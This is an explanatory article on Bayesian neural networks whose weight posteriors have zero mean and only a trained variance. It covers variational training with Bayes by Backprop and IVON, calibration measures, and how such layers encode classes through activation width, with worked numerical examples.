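# Bayesian neural networks with variance-only weight posteriors: what their uncertainty captures and how their predictions are averaged

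## Neural networks with random weights

A neural network is a function with a large number of adjustable constants, called weights. Ordinary training searches for one good value for each weight, while a Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution for each weight. To make a prediction, one draws a complete set of weights at random from these distributions, computes the output, repeats this with fresh draws and averages the results. The average often predicts better than a single draw, and the disagreement between draws gives some indication of how far to trust the average.

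In most networks with random weights, the mean of each weight's distribution (its centre) stores what the network has learned, and the variance (its width) represents uncertainty about it. *Variance Networks* (Neklyudov, Molchanov and colleagues, 2019) introduced networks in which every weight in one or more layers has a variance-only posterior, a distribution with a mean of zero, so that only its variance depends on the training data. These networks still classified small images about as well as ordinary ones.

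### From inputs to probabilities

A network is a chain of layers. Each layer receives a list of numbers $a_1, \dots, a_I$, which for the first layer are the raw input (the brightness of each pixel, say) and for later layers are the outputs of the layer before. Every unit $j$ in the layer computes a weighted sum,

$$b_j = \sum_{i=1}^{I} a_i w_{ij},$$

usually with a constant, the bias, added on. The sum $b_j$ is the unit's activation. A fixed function, the non-linearity, then transforms it. The most common choice is the rectifier or ReLU, $\max(0, b)$, which passes positive numbers through and replaces negative ones by zero. Another is the hyperbolic tangent, tanh, which squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1 and treats positive and negative inputs as mirror images. With inputs 1 and 2 and weights 0.5 and −1, the activation is −1.5, which the ReLU turns into 0 and tanh into about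 −0.91. Without non-linearities the chain would be pointless, since a weighted sum of weighted sums is just another weighted sum.

A classifier's last layer has one unit per class, and the activations of these units are called logits. Logits can be any real numbers, so the softmax function converts them into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. For example, logits of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The largest probability is the network's confidence in its answer.

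### From one set of weights to a distribution

Random weights usually follow a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve, written $N(\mu, \sigma^2)$, where the mean $\mu$ is its centre and the variance $\sigma^2$ measures its spread. About 95% of draws land within two standard deviations ($2\sigma$) of the mean. A weight with mean 0.8 and standard deviation 0.1 therefore usually falls between 0.6 and 1.0. A weight with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.8 is as likely to be negative as positive, so only its typical size is predictable.

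Bayes' rule determines which distribution the weights should have once there is data. One starts from a prior $p(w)$, a distribution over weights chosen before seeing any data, very often a Gaussian with mean zero. The likelihood $p(D \mid w)$ is the probability that a network with weights $w$ assigns to the labels in the training data $D$. Multiplying the two and rescaling gives the posterior, the distribution of the weights after seeing the data:

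$$p(w \mid D) = \frac{p(D \mid w)\, p(w)}{p(D)}.$$

Suppose that only two settings of the weights were possible, A and B, and that both were equally plausible beforehand. Network A gives the training labels a probability of 0.3, network B only 0.1. The products with the prior are 0.15 and 0.05, their sum $p(D)$ is 0.2, and the posterior probabilities are therefore 0.75 for A and 0.25 for B. Now a new photograph arrives. A gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 and B gives it 0.5. The Bayesian answer does not pick the better network. It averages both, in proportion to their posterior probabilities: 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.8. For a real network the same average runs over all possible weights and has the name predictive distribution,

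$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, w)\, p(w \mid D)\, dw.$$

With two candidates, this is a one-line sum. For a real network, both it and $p(D)$ are infeasible to compute, because they require adding up over every combination of values that the weights could take. Trying ten values for each weight would take $10^{100}$ passes through the data for a network with only a hundred weights, and useful networks have millions. The non-linearities rule out a formula that would avoid the sum. Sommer and Rügamer (2026), in *Position*, identify the number of weights as the central difficulty.

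What one can compute is an average over a manageable number $S$ of draws from the posterior:

$$p(y \mid x, D) \approx \frac{1}{S} \sum_{s=1}^{S} p(y \mid x, w^{(s)}).$$

Every draw counts equally here, since probable weights already turn up more often. The hard part is now to obtain the draws.

*Bayesian Learning via Stochastic Dynamics* (Neal, 1992) was an early demonstration that averaging networks drawn from the weight posterior can improve predictions. Neal used a network with 16 hidden units to learn the position of a two-jointed robot arm from two input numbers, with 200 noisy training examples. He simulated a random process that, run for long enough, visits weight settings in proportion to their posterior probability. The run took half a million gradient computations, about four hours on the machine used, and Neal discarded the first half. Averaging the outputs of the remaining 250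 networks gave a squared error of 0.00559 on test data. This was slightly better than any result from conventional training, and the method needed no separate validation data to decide when to stop. A large improvement wasn't possible, because the noise Neal had added to the arm positions accounts for about 0.005 of the error. A plot of the individual networks' outputs showed that they spread apart for inputs outside the two regions that had supplied the training data.

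For a long time, sampling of this kind was too slow for large networks. Sommer and Rügamer argue that this has changed, and that once each run has a good starting point, sampling takes roughly as much computation as the training that produced the starting point. Their examples mostly have between ten and a few hundred million sampled weights.

The other approach, which leads to variance-only posteriors, replaces the true posterior with a simpler distribution that is easy to sample from, called the variational posterior. This is typically an independent Gaussian for each weight, with a trainable mean and variance. Training maximizes the evidence lower bound (ELBO), which is a measure of how well the sampled networks fit the data minus a measure of how far the distribution is from the prior. The Gaussian has two trainable parameters per weight, whereas an ordinary network has one and a variance-only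 layer trains only the variance.

Averaging still takes a lot of computation at prediction time, because a hundred draws require a hundred runs of the network. A common shortcut replaces every weight with its mean and runs the network once. *Calibrated Sampling-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Bayesian Deep Learning* (2026) compares the number of passes each method needs and notes that the shortcut discards the variances. This loss is tolerable for most Bayesian networks.

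### Judging predicted probabilities

Accuracy is the share of test cases in which a classifier gives the right class the highest probability. It doesn't depend on how high that probability is, so a correct prediction made with 51% confidence counts the same as one made with 99% confidence.

The negative log-likelihood is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct class, averaged over the test cases. Lower values are better. A probability of 0.8 on the correct class contributes 0.22 and a probability of 0.01 contributes 4.61, so a few confident mistakes can dominate the score.

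A classifier is calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right. In *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Valdenegro-Toro (2026) explains that about 30% of all predictions made with 30% confidence should be correct. Suppose two classifiers sort 100 photographs into cats and dogs, and each gets 70 right. If the first always reports a confidence of 0.9 and the second always reports 0.7, they have the same accuracy, but the first is overconfident by 0.2 and the second is perfectly calibrated. Their negative log-likelihoods also differ, at 0.76 for the first and 0.61 for the second. The expected calibration error, a common summary measure, groups predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the bins, weighting each bin by its number of predictions. It is 0.2 for the first classifier and 0 for the second.

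However, a calibrated method can still be uninformative. The second classifier reports 0.7 for every photograph, which does not help find the 30 mistakes. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) warn of this in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, and add that the expected calibration error depends on the choice of bins. The negative log-likelihood is a stricter test, because on average only the true probabilities achieve its best value.

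Two models can also differ little on one score and more on another. Sommer and Rügamer report a comparison of sampling with a deep ensemble on ResNet-18, an image classifier with 11.2 million weights. A deep ensemble averages the predicted probabilities of several networks trained separately from different random starts. Averaging over sampled weights raised accuracy only from the ensemble's 90% to 91%, but it cut the negative log-likelihood from 0.30 to 0.26. Sommer and Rügamer chose this example for a position paper in favour of sampling, so the figures show what sampling can achieve but not how it typically performs.

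### Unfamiliar inputs and two kinds of uncertainty

All of these scores usually come from test data that resemble the training data, but in use a network also meets inputs that do not. Most papers call these unfamiliar inputs out-of-distribution. For a classifier of cats and dogs, Valdenegro-Toro counts foxes, ducks and houses as unfamiliar, but also cats of a breed missing from the training photographs. A network trained only on photographs can also fail on a drawing of a dog. The softmax cannot abstain, because its probabilities must add up to one over the classes the network has, so for a picture of a house it divides the probability between cat and dog. Nothing guarantees that the split will be close to even or that another signal will reveal the problem. Inputs far from the training data are generally easier to detect than inputs close to it. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection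 of small colour photographs in ten classes, handwritten digits are a far case and CIFAR-100, a similar collection with a hundred other classes, is a near one.

A prediction can be uncertain for two reasons. Epistemic uncertainty is the part that more data would remove. For example, a network trained on pictures of a hundred dogs and one cat will do badly on cats, and training it on more cat pictures fixes this. Aleatoric uncertainty is inherent in the outcome. In Valdenegro-Toro's example, repeated measurements of a table with a ruler differ slightly, and taking more of them does not make any single one less noisy. Labels are also noisy when annotators disagree about what a picture shows.

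The distinction is useful, but Gillis and Trappenberg call it a modelling convention because the same variability can fall on either side, depending on the type of model and the information it receives. For example, a classifier may be unable to identify the subject of a blurred photograph from the pixels alone, but able to if it also has the photographer's notes.

In a Bayesian network, the spread of the posterior is meant to represent the epistemic part of the uncertainty. As data accumulate, fewer settings of the weights remain plausible, so the posterior narrows and networks drawn from it make more similar predictions. Where data are missing, their predictions can differ, as those of Neal's networks did outside their training regions. The aleatoric part remains even if the weights are known exactly, and it appears as a softmax output that spreads probability over several classes.

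### Learned information in the variances

On this usual reading, a wide weight distribution means that the data have not determined the weight's value. The success of the mean-weight shortcut fits this reading well. If a network performs nearly as well with every weight set to its mean, the means must contain most of what it has learned.

The shortcut of predicting with mean weights fails completely for the networks of Neklyudov and colleagues. They compared two versions of one image classifier on CIFAR-10. The first used dropout, which randomly switches off units during training. It reached 93.1% accuracy with mean weights and 93.4% when its predictions were averaged over 20 draws. The second had several layers whose weight means had shrunk to almost zero. It also reached 93.4% when averaged over 20 draws, but only 10.0% with mean weights, the same as guessing among ten classes. With the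 means at zero, those layers output zero for every image, so the later layers receive no information about the image.

This makes the variances hard to interpret. If they all shrank to zero as data accumulated, every weight in a variance-only layer would be zero, so the weights have to stay random however much data there is. Their spread therefore cannot simply measure ignorance, and it is an open question whether disagreement between draws still indicates how reliable such a network's predictions are. The 2019 classifiers were small, and their tasks were easy by current standards. They show that networks can learn through their variances, but not that doing so is a good idea.

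Another family of methods is easy to confuse with this one because it shares the same name. *Reliable training and estimation of variance networks* (Detlefsen, Jørgensen and Hauberg, 2019) uses "variance networks" to mean networks that output a variance. Such models, which date from 1994, predict a number and how widely the true value is likely to scatter around it. Their weights are fixed numbers, and the variance belongs to the outcome $y$. On a toy problem with inputs between 0 and 10, Detlefsen and colleagues found that standard training fitted the mean almost perfectly but underestimated the variance. Outside that range, the mean predictions were poor, yet the predicted variance did not grow. *Deep Heteroskedastic Regression* (2026) fits a simple variance predictor to the internal representations of a network that has already been trained.

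The second family adds variance around the means of a model that already works. The Laplace approximation, which Gillis and Trappenberg describe, centres a Gaussian on the trained weights and derives its width from the curvature of the training loss there. Bergna, Depeweg and colleagues (2026), in *Activation-Space Uncertainty Quantification for Pretrained Networks*, keep the weights fixed and replace each non-linearity with a distribution over functions whose mean is exactly the original non-linearity. *Post-Hoc Uncertainty Quantification in Pre-Trained Neural Networks via Activation-Level Gaussian Processes* (2025), an earlier paper on the same approach, states that only the variance is learned, which is also true of a variance-only posterior. But setting the variances to zero in these methods gives back the original model, whereas in a variance-only layer it erases everything the layer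 has learned.

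## How variational training fits a mean and a variance for each weight

The usual variational posterior is an independent Gaussian for each weight, $q(w_i) = N(\mu_i, \sigma_i^2)$. This independence assumption is called the mean-field assumption. Hinton and Van Camp suggested fitting a distribution over the weights in this way in 1993, and Graves returned to the idea in 2011. *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks* (Blundell, Cornebise and colleagues, 2015) introduced Bayes by Backprop, the best-known method for doing this.

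### The objective

The KL divergence measures how far one distribution is from another. For $q$ and $p$ it is the average, over draws from $q$, of how much more probable the draw is under $q$ than under $p$:

$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = \mathbb{E}_{q}\left[\log q(w) - \log p(w)\right].$$

It is zero only when the two are equal. Ideally, training would minimize the divergence from $q$ to the posterior, but the posterior contains the infeasible quantity $p(D)$. Substituting Bayes' rule shows that this does no harm:

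$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p(w \mid D)) = \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p(w)) - \mathbb{E}_{q}\left[\log p(D \mid w)\right] + \log p(D).$$

The last term doesn't depend on $q$, so an optimizer can ignore it. Minimizing the other two terms is the same as maximizing the evidence lower bound,

$$\mathrm{ELBO} = \mathbb{E}_{q}\left[\log p(D \mid w)\right] - \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p(w)).$$

The KL term penalizes the approximate posterior for moving away from the prior. The ELBO and the divergence between the approximate and true posteriors add up to $\log p(D)$, the log evidence. Since a divergence is never negative, the ELBO can't exceed the log evidence, which is why it is called the evidence lower bound.

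For Gaussians the charge has a simple formula. Take one weight with a standard normal prior, $N(0, 1)$. The average of $\log q(w)$ is $-\tfrac12 \ln(2\pi\sigma^2) - \tfrac12$, and the average of $\log p(w)$ is $-\tfrac12\ln(2\pi) - \tfrac12(\mu^2 + \sigma^2)$. Subtracting the second from the first gives

$$\mathrm{KL} = \tfrac12\left(\mu^2 + \sigma^2 - \ln \sigma^2 - 1\right).$$

With a standard normal prior, a weight with mean 0.8 and standard deviation 0.1 adds a KL penalty of 2.13 to the training loss. The mean contributes only 0.32 of this, and the other 1.81 comes from the weight's distribution being so much narrower than the prior. A weight with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.8 adds only 0.04. Because the weights are independent, the network's total penalty is the sum over its weights.

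### One training step

Suppose a model has a single weight $w$ and predicts $2w$ for an input of 2. The training set has one example, with input 2 and correct output 1, and the output noise has variance 1. The loss is the negative log-likelihood, which is $\tfrac12(2w - 1)^2$ plus a constant. The weight currently has mean 0.8 and standard deviation 0.1.

The step begins with a random number $\varepsilon$ from the standard normal distribution, say −0.5. The weight for this step is

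$$w = \mu + \sigma\varepsilon = 0.8 + 0.1 \times (-0.5) = 0.75.$$

The model outputs 1.5, which is 0.5 too high, and the loss is 0.125. Backpropagation, the standard method for computing slopes in a network, gives the loss a slope of 1 with respect to $w$.

Training has to change $\mu$ and $\sigma$ rather than $w$, so the step builds the weight from separate noise, which is called the reparameterization trick. A random draw from $N(\mu, \sigma^2)$ has no obvious slope with respect to $\mu$ or $\sigma$, but once $\varepsilon$ is fixed, $w$ is an ordinary function of both, with slope 1 in $\mu$ and slope $\varepsilon$ in $\sigma$. The data therefore contribute a gradient of 1 for the mean and $1 \times (-0.5) = -0.5$ for the standard deviation.

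The KL term adds gradients of $\mu$ for the mean and $\sigma - 1/\sigma$ for the standard deviation, which here are 0.8 and −9.9. The total gradients are 1.8 and −10.4. With a learning rate of 0.01, the mean falls to 0.782 and the standard deviation rises to 0.204.

This model is simple enough to have an exact posterior, with mean 0.4 and standard deviation 0.45, so both numbers moved in the right direction. A single step can go the wrong way, because its direction depends on the draw. But Blundell and colleagues proved that gradients of this form are unbiased, meaning their average over the noise is the true gradient of the objective. To keep the standard deviation positive, they train an unrestricted number $\rho$ and set $\sigma = \ln(1 + e^{\rho})$.

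A full network works the same way, with one $\varepsilon$ for every weight. One forward and one backward pass supply the slope for each weight, exactly as in ordinary training, and both updates reuse it. Three details matter in practice:

- **Minibatches.** Training processes a small batch of examples at a time, but the KL term belongs to the data set as a whole. If there are $M$ batches, each can carry $1/M$ of it. Blundell and colleagues preferred to put about half of it on the first batch, a quarter on the second, and so on, so that the prior dominates early and the data later.
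- **Number of draws.** More draws per step give less noisy gradients but cost more passes. Wenger, Coker and colleagues (2025), in *Variational Deep Learning via Implicit Regularization*, found that a single draw is enough if the learning rate is small. This slows training down, but momentum (averaging gradients over recent steps) or additional steps make up the difference.
- **Other priors.** Blundell and colleagues got their best results with a mixture of a wide and a narrow Gaussian, which favours weights near zero. There is no simple formula for the KL term in this case, so they estimated it by evaluating $\log q(w) - \log p(w)$ at the drawn weight.

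### Drawing the noise per activation

The basic method draws one set of weights for the whole minibatch, so every example shares the same noise. *Variational Dropout and the Local Reparameterization Trick* (Kingma, Salimans and Welling, 2015) showed that the resulting correlation between examples adds variance to the estimated loss that doesn't shrink as the batch grows. The rest of the variance is inversely proportional to the batch size, so the part due to correlation can dominate even with moderately large batches.

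Drawing separate weights for each example would remove the correlation, but a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 units has a million weights, so it would need a million random numbers per example. Kingma and colleagues avoided this by noticing that the weights affect the loss only through the activations. Recall that unit $j$ computes $b_j = \sum_i a_i w_{ij}$. For given inputs $a_i$, each product $a_i w_{ij}$ is a Gaussian variable with mean $a_i \mu_{ij}$ and variance $a_i^2 \sigma_{ij}^2$. A sum of independent Gaussian variables is again Gaussian, and the means and variances add up:

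$$b_j \sim N\left(\sum_i a_i \mu_{ij},\; \sum_i a_i^2 \sigma_{ij}^2\right).$$

So there is no need to draw the weights. One can compute the two sums and draw the activation itself as

$$b_j = \sum_i a_i \mu_{ij} + \zeta_j \sqrt{\sum_i a_i^2 \sigma_{ij}^2}, \qquad \zeta_j \sim N(0, 1).$$

For example, with inputs 1 and 2, weight means 0.5 and −1, and weight standard deviations 0.2 and 0.1, the activation has mean −1.5 and variance $1 \times 0.04 + 4 \times 0.01 = 0.08$, so its standard deviation is about 0.28. The variance doesn't depend on the weight means.

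This local reparameterization trick needs one random number per unit instead of one per weight, a thousand times fewer in the layer above. It also gives less noisy gradients for the variances, because only one noise value influences each activation. When the weights are sampled instead, a thousand noise values influence each activation, and it is hard to tell how any one of them affected the loss.

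The examples in a batch no longer pass through the same random network, but this doesn't harm training because the expected log-likelihood is a sum with one term per example. Each term depends only on the distribution of that example's activations.

In deeper layers the inputs $a_i$ are random, but their values have already been sampled in earlier layers, so they are fixed numbers in the layer's computation. *Calibrated Sampling-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Bayesian Deep Learning* instead passes a mean and a variance from layer to layer without sampling. The variance of an activation then also includes a contribution from the variance of its inputs.

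### What the fitted variance responds to

In the one-weight example, the data's gradient for $\sigma$ was the slope of the loss times $\varepsilon$. If the loss is linear near the mean, the slope is the same for every draw and the product averages to zero. If the loss curves upwards, the slope is larger at draws above the mean than at draws below it, so the product is positive on average and training reduces $\sigma$. For Gaussian noise this average is exactly $\sigma H$, where $H$ is the curvature (second derivative) of the total loss over the training set, averaged over the draws of the weights.

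At the optimum, this has to balance the gradient of the KL term:

$$\sigma H + \sigma - \frac{1}{\sigma} = 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \sigma^2 = \frac{1}{H + 1}.$$

The 1 in the denominator comes from the standard normal prior. In the example the curvature is 4, which gives a variance of 0.2, the exact value. With a hundred such examples the curvature would be 400 and the standard deviation about 0.05.

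A fitted variance therefore indicates how much noise one weight can have without greatly increasing the loss. If a pixel is black (zero) in every training image, a weight attached to it has no effect on the loss, so $H$ is zero and the weight keeps the prior's variance of 1. More data of the same sort would not change this. The formula also gives a variance larger than the prior's when the loss curves downwards on average, because noise in the weight then improves the fit.

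The mean-field assumption makes many variances too small. Suppose the data determine only the sum of two weights, through a loss of $50(w_1 + w_2 - 1)^2$. Under the exact posterior, $w_1$ has a standard deviation of 0.71, because $w_2$ can compensate for changes in $w_1$. Independent Gaussians can't represent this compensation, so each weight has to be precise by itself, and the formula gives a standard deviation of 0.10. Real networks have many weights that can compensate for one another, so a small fitted variance doesn't prove that the data have determined the weight.

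The noise also affects where the means settle, because training minimizes the loss averaged over a neighbourhood and not the loss at one point. If the loss rises steeply on one side of a minimum, the mean shifts away from that side. Sklaviadis, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *The Bayesian Learning Rule Beyond KL Geometry*, illustrate this with a small logistic regression, where the Gaussian's mean visibly shifts away from the best single setting of the weights because a Gaussian always gives some probability to the high-loss region. They also derive bounded distributions without tails, whose means can stay closer to that best setting.

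In the one-weight example, the data's gradient pushes $\sigma$ towards zero on average over the draws, and only the KL term pushes back. Wenger and colleagues removed the KL term and trained on the expected loss alone. Their argument relies on the network having more weights than it needs to fit the data, so that many distributions fit perfectly, including some with large variances. They proved for linear models that gradient descent started from the prior ends at the perfectly fitting distribution closest to the prior in 2-Wasserstein distance, but for deep networks the evidence is experimental.

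### IVON: the variance as a by-product of optimization

Bayes by Backprop applies ordinary gradient descent to $\mu$ and $\sigma$ as two unrelated parameters, and it never scaled well. The natural gradient instead measures the size of a step by how much it changes the distribution, not by how much it changes $\mu$ and $\sigma$. Moving the mean by 0.1 barely changes the distribution of a weight with standard deviation 1, but it shifts the distribution of a weight with standard deviation 0.01 by ten standard deviations. Natural-gradient methods therefore take large steps for uncertain weights and small steps for precise ones. Sklaviadis and colleagues note that for models whose posterior belongs to the same family as $q$, such as the one-weight example, a single full-size step reproduces Bayes' rule exactly.

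The current standard method of this kind is IVON, short for Improved Variational Online Newton, from Shen, Daheim and colleagues (2024), in *Variational Learning is Effective for Large Deep Networks*. Each step draws weights $w = \mu + \sigma\varepsilon$ and computes the gradient $\hat g$ of the average loss per example. The gradient also yields an estimate of the curvature,

$$\hat h = \hat g \cdot \frac{w - \mu}{\sigma^2} = \frac{\hat g\,\varepsilon}{\sigma},$$

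which is the product of slope and noise from above, divided by $\sigma$, because $w - \mu$ equals $\sigma\varepsilon$ and so cancels one factor of $\sigma$. IVON keeps a running average $h$ of these estimates and computes the standard deviation directly from it:

$$\sigma = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\lambda\,(h + \delta)}}.$$

Here $\delta$ is the weight decay, a constant that pulls weights towards zero, and $\lambda$ is the effective sample size. For $N$ training examples, setting $\lambda = N$ and $\delta = 1/N$ gives the earlier formula $\sigma^2 = 1/(H + 1)$, since the total curvature $H$ is $N$ times the average $h$. The update of the mean divides the gradient by the same $h + \delta$.

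Individual curvature estimates are very noisy. In the one-weight example the true curvature is 4, but the draw of −0.5 gives an estimate of −5. IVON therefore keeps a running average in which each new estimate typically has a weight of about one in 100,000, and it adds a term to the update that prevents $h + \delta$ from becoming negative. An earlier natural-gradient method, VOGN, avoided negative values by squaring each example's gradient separately. For a small image classifier, the separate squaring nearly doubled training time and memory without improving accuracy.

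The effective sample size $\lambda$ sets the overall amount of noise. Setting $\lambda$ to the number of training examples gives the ordinary ELBO. A smaller value trains as if there were fewer examples, which makes every weight noisier, and a larger value has the opposite effect. Since $\lambda$ is under a square root, multiplying it by four halves the standard deviations if $h$ and $\delta$ stay the same. Shen and colleagues warn that too small a value makes training unstable, while too large a value makes the draws so similar that there is little benefit in having a distribution.

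In *Parameter Exploration for RLVR via Variational Learning* (2026), Venkatkrishna, Daheim and Gurevych describe a $\lambda$ of $10^9$ as common. With $h + \delta$ equal to 0.001, this gives a standard deviation of 0.001. When $\lambda$ is far above the number of examples, $\sigma$ is a tuned setting and understates the uncertainty the ELBO would assign to the weights.

### Cost and stability in 2025 and 2026

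For years, variational training had a reputation for being expensive and inaccurate. The cost objection has largely gone. The usual optimizer for large networks, AdamW, already keeps a running average of squared gradients for every weight, and IVON stores its curvature estimate in place of it. The second parameter per weight therefore takes up no additional room in principle. Shen and colleagues measured the following:

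| Network | Hours, AdamW | Hours, IVON | Memory, AdamW | Memory, IVON |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 (image classifier) | 0.38 | 0.38 | 1.7 GB | 1.7 GB |
| GPT-2 (language model), 125 million weights | 15.0 | 18.5 | 21.8 GB | 23.2 GB |
| GPT-2, 355 million weights | 37.5 | 44.7 | 23.7 GB | 27.7 GB |

The language models took about 20% longer to train, which Shen and colleagues attribute to drawing the weights and to code they had not fully optimized. Papers from 2026, including *Calibrated Sampling-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Bayesian Deep Learning* and Qchohi and Rossi's *A Bayesian Perspective on the Role of Epistemic Uncertainty for Delayed Generalization*, describe the computation required as comparable to that of standard optimizers. Prediction is now the computationally demanding step if one averages over many draws.

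Accuracy is no longer a strong objection to variational training either. On ImageNet (1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes), a ResNet-50 trained with IVON reached 77.3% using only its mean weights. Plain stochastic gradient descent, the stronger competitor for this type of network, reached 76.6%, and AdamW reached 75.2%. Averaging over draws from the posterior improves IVON's accuracy slightly. For the largest language model, with 773 million weights, perplexity (the exponential of the average negative log-likelihood per token, so lower is better) was 12.6 with IVON and 13.0 with AdamW.

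Later comparisons mostly show small gains. In *Improving Audio Question Answering with Variational Inference* (2026), IVON's mean weights were more accurate than AdamW's weights on two sets of questions (89.0% against 88.6% and 85.0% against 84.2%) and slightly less accurate on a third (67.2% against 67.4%). *Practical Bayesian Inference for Speech SNNs* (Abdennadher and Garner, 2026) reports a larger gain for spiking networks, whose units communicate in discrete pulses. The IVON-trained network, with predictions averaged over 20 draws of its weights, recognized 79.9% of spoken commands, compared with 77.0% for the Adam-trained network. But the two training runs also differed in batch size and dropout, so the optimizer may not account for the whole difference.

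Venkatkrishna and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train language models with 7 billion weights, and used IVON's noise to make the models try more varied solutions. Their best variant raised the average score on six mathematics benchmarks from 43.0% to 44.0% for one model and from 45.4% to 46.9% for another, with the same number of attempted solutions.

The remaining complaint is that training can be unstable. Herbrich, Schlosser and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Message Approximation (DMA)*, trained a network with only 83 weights on 200 data points. They searched for the best IVON settings on one data set, then used those settings on 20 newly generated data sets. Training diverged on 14 of them and produced no usable posterior.

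Herbrich and colleagues' comparison of their own method with IVON has weaknesses. They variously give the size of their search as 128, 160 and 54 combinations. They used all 200 points at every step, a learning rate of 0.6, and a running average in which each new curvature estimate had a weight of one in 10,000. Shen and colleagues had warned that this can be unstable, and they recommend a slower average than any in the search. Herbrich and colleagues also describe IVON as averaging squared gradients, which is not the published rule. Their result shows that settings chosen on one small problem may fail on the next, but it is weak evidence about IVON with the recommended settings.

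IVON's developers also found that its settings affect accuracy. For a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, starting the curvature average at 0.5 gave 92.7% accuracy, and values between 0.1 and 5 gave results within half a percentage point of that. Starting at 0.001, which makes the initial weights very noisy, gave 9.9%, no better than guessing. IVON also works poorly with batch normalization, a common type of layer that rescales activations using statistics of the current batch. Abdennadher and Garner had to freeze those statistics to keep training stable under random weights.

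## How a layer with zero-mean weights carries information

In a variance layer, every weight has a mean of zero and training adjusts only the variances. Setting each mean to zero in the activation formula of the local reparameterization trick leaves

$$b_j = \zeta_j \sqrt{\sum_i a_i^2 \sigma_{ij}^2}, \qquad \zeta_j \sim N(0, 1).$$

For every input, unit $j$ has a Gaussian activation centred on zero, and the input affects only its standard deviation, $s_j = \sqrt{\sum_i a_i^2 \sigma_{ij}^2}$. The activation is equally likely to be positive or negative whatever the input, so its sign carries no information. Its magnitude does, because a wider Gaussian tends to produce values farther from zero.

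Suppose a unit receives two pixels through zero-mean weights with standard deviations 3 and 0.3. Class A images have pixel values (1, 0), and class B images have (0, 1). The activation then has standard deviation 3 for class A and 0.3 for class B. If both pixels are 1, the standard deviation is $\sqrt{9 + 0.09} \approx 3.01$, barely more than with the first pixel alone.

An ordinary unit can subtract one input from another by giving the first a negative weight. A variance unit can't, because the terms $a_i^2\sigma_{ij}^2$ are never negative, so lighting another pixel can only widen the Gaussian. It also responds the same way to an input and to that input with every sign reversed. If the task depends on which of two pixels is brighter, different units have to respond to different pixels, and a later layer has to compare their responses.

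Gradient descent can train these widths because positive and negative draws push them in the same direction. Suppose the second weight still has a standard deviation of 0.6 and the input is an image of class B. With noise of 1.5 the activation is 0.9, which later layers misclassify as class A. Moving the activation towards zero would reduce the loss, so the slope of the loss with respect to $b$ is positive. Multiplying by the noise gives a positive slope for $\sigma$, and training reduces $\sigma$. With noise of −1.5 the activation is −0.9 and the slope with respect to $b$ is negative, but multiplying by −1.5 makes the slope for $\sigma$ positive too. The slope for a weight mean has no noise factor, so the two draws would push the mean in opposite directions and cancel out. This holds as long as the later layers respond only to the activation's size.

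For ordinary posteriors, the variance of an output limits how much the noise can matter. *Singular Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) uses a standard inequality for a random output $Z$ and a loss $\ell$ whose slope changes by at most $\beta$ per unit of output:

$$\left|\,\mathbb{E}[\ell(Z)] - \ell(\mathbb{E}[Z])\,\right| \le \frac{\beta}{2}\,\mathrm{Var}(Z).$$

When the loss is half the squared error, $\beta$ is 1. If an output has a variance of 0.08, replacing it with its mean then changes the average loss by at most 0.04, which does little harm. If the output has a standard deviation of 3, its variance is 9 and the bound rises to 4.5. The inequality still holds for a variance layer, but the bound is too loose to justify replacing the output with its mean.

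### Telling two classes apart by size

Consider a later layer that receives only the activation from the two-pixel example, and suppose the two classes are equally common. The best rule is to choose the class whose Gaussian has the higher density at the observed value. The two densities are equal where

$$\frac{1}{3}\, e^{-b^2/18} = \frac{1}{0.3}\, e^{-b^2/0.18}.$$

Taking logarithms gives $\ln 10 = 5.5\,b^2$, so the threshold is at $|b| \approx 0.65$. The rule assigns activations further from zero than this to A and the rest to B.

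A single draw misclassifies class A about 17% of the time, because a Gaussian with standard deviation 3 often falls within 0.65 of zero. It misclassifies class B only about 3% of the time, because 0.65 is more than two standard deviations from zero when the standard deviation is 0.3.

These percentages are shares of draws. If a whole batch shares one set of weights, 17% of draws misclassify every class-A image in it, because all of these images depend on the same small weight. Neklyudov and colleagues draw separate noise for each image in a batch, so each pass would misclassify about 17% of the class-A images.

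More units reduce the error without any averaging over draws. Each unit has its own weights, so for a given image the activations are independent. The best rule for $n$ units with the same two widths averages the squares of their activations and compares the result with $0.65^2 \approx 0.42$. The errors for a single draw are then:

| Units | Class A misclassified | Class B misclassified |
|---|---|---|
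| 1 | 17% | 3% |
| 2 | 4.5% | 1.0% |
| 4 | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| 8 | 0.004% | 0.001% |

The error depends on the ratio of the two widths, not their difference. Here the ratio is ten, which is a favorable case. With a ratio of two, a single unit is wrong about a third of the time, but 25 units together are wrong only about 1% of the time. A layer with hundreds of units can therefore work with ratios fairly close to one, which helps explain why single draws from a trained variance network can be accurate.

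### Repeated and complementary codes

With more than two classes, the units of a variance layer can separate the classes in the same way (repeated codes) or in different ways (complementary codes). Neklyudov and colleagues observed both on a toy problem with four classes.

A layer with two units and widths between 0.3 and 3 can encode four classes with a repeated or a complementary code. In a repeated code, both units have widths of 0.3, 0.65, 1.4 and 3 for the four classes. The second unit measures the same quantity again, and the best rule classifies about 64% of single draws correctly. In a complementary code, each unit has only two widths, 0.3 and 3. The first unit is wide for classes 1 and 2, and the second for classes 1 and 3, so each class has its own combination. A single draw identifies each unit's width correctly about 90% of the time, and both widths, which determine the class,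 about 81% of the time. With two classes there is only one distinction to make, so extra units can only repeat it.

The codes also respond differently to changes in contrast. Doubling every input doubles every width. In the repeated code, neighbouring classes are only a factor of about 2.2 apart, so an image with doubled contrast looks much like one from the next class up. In the complementary code, a class with widths 3 and 0.3 moves to 6 and 0.6, but the ratio stays at ten, so a later layer that compares the units can still recognize the class. This doesn't work for classes 1 and 4, whose two widths are equal.

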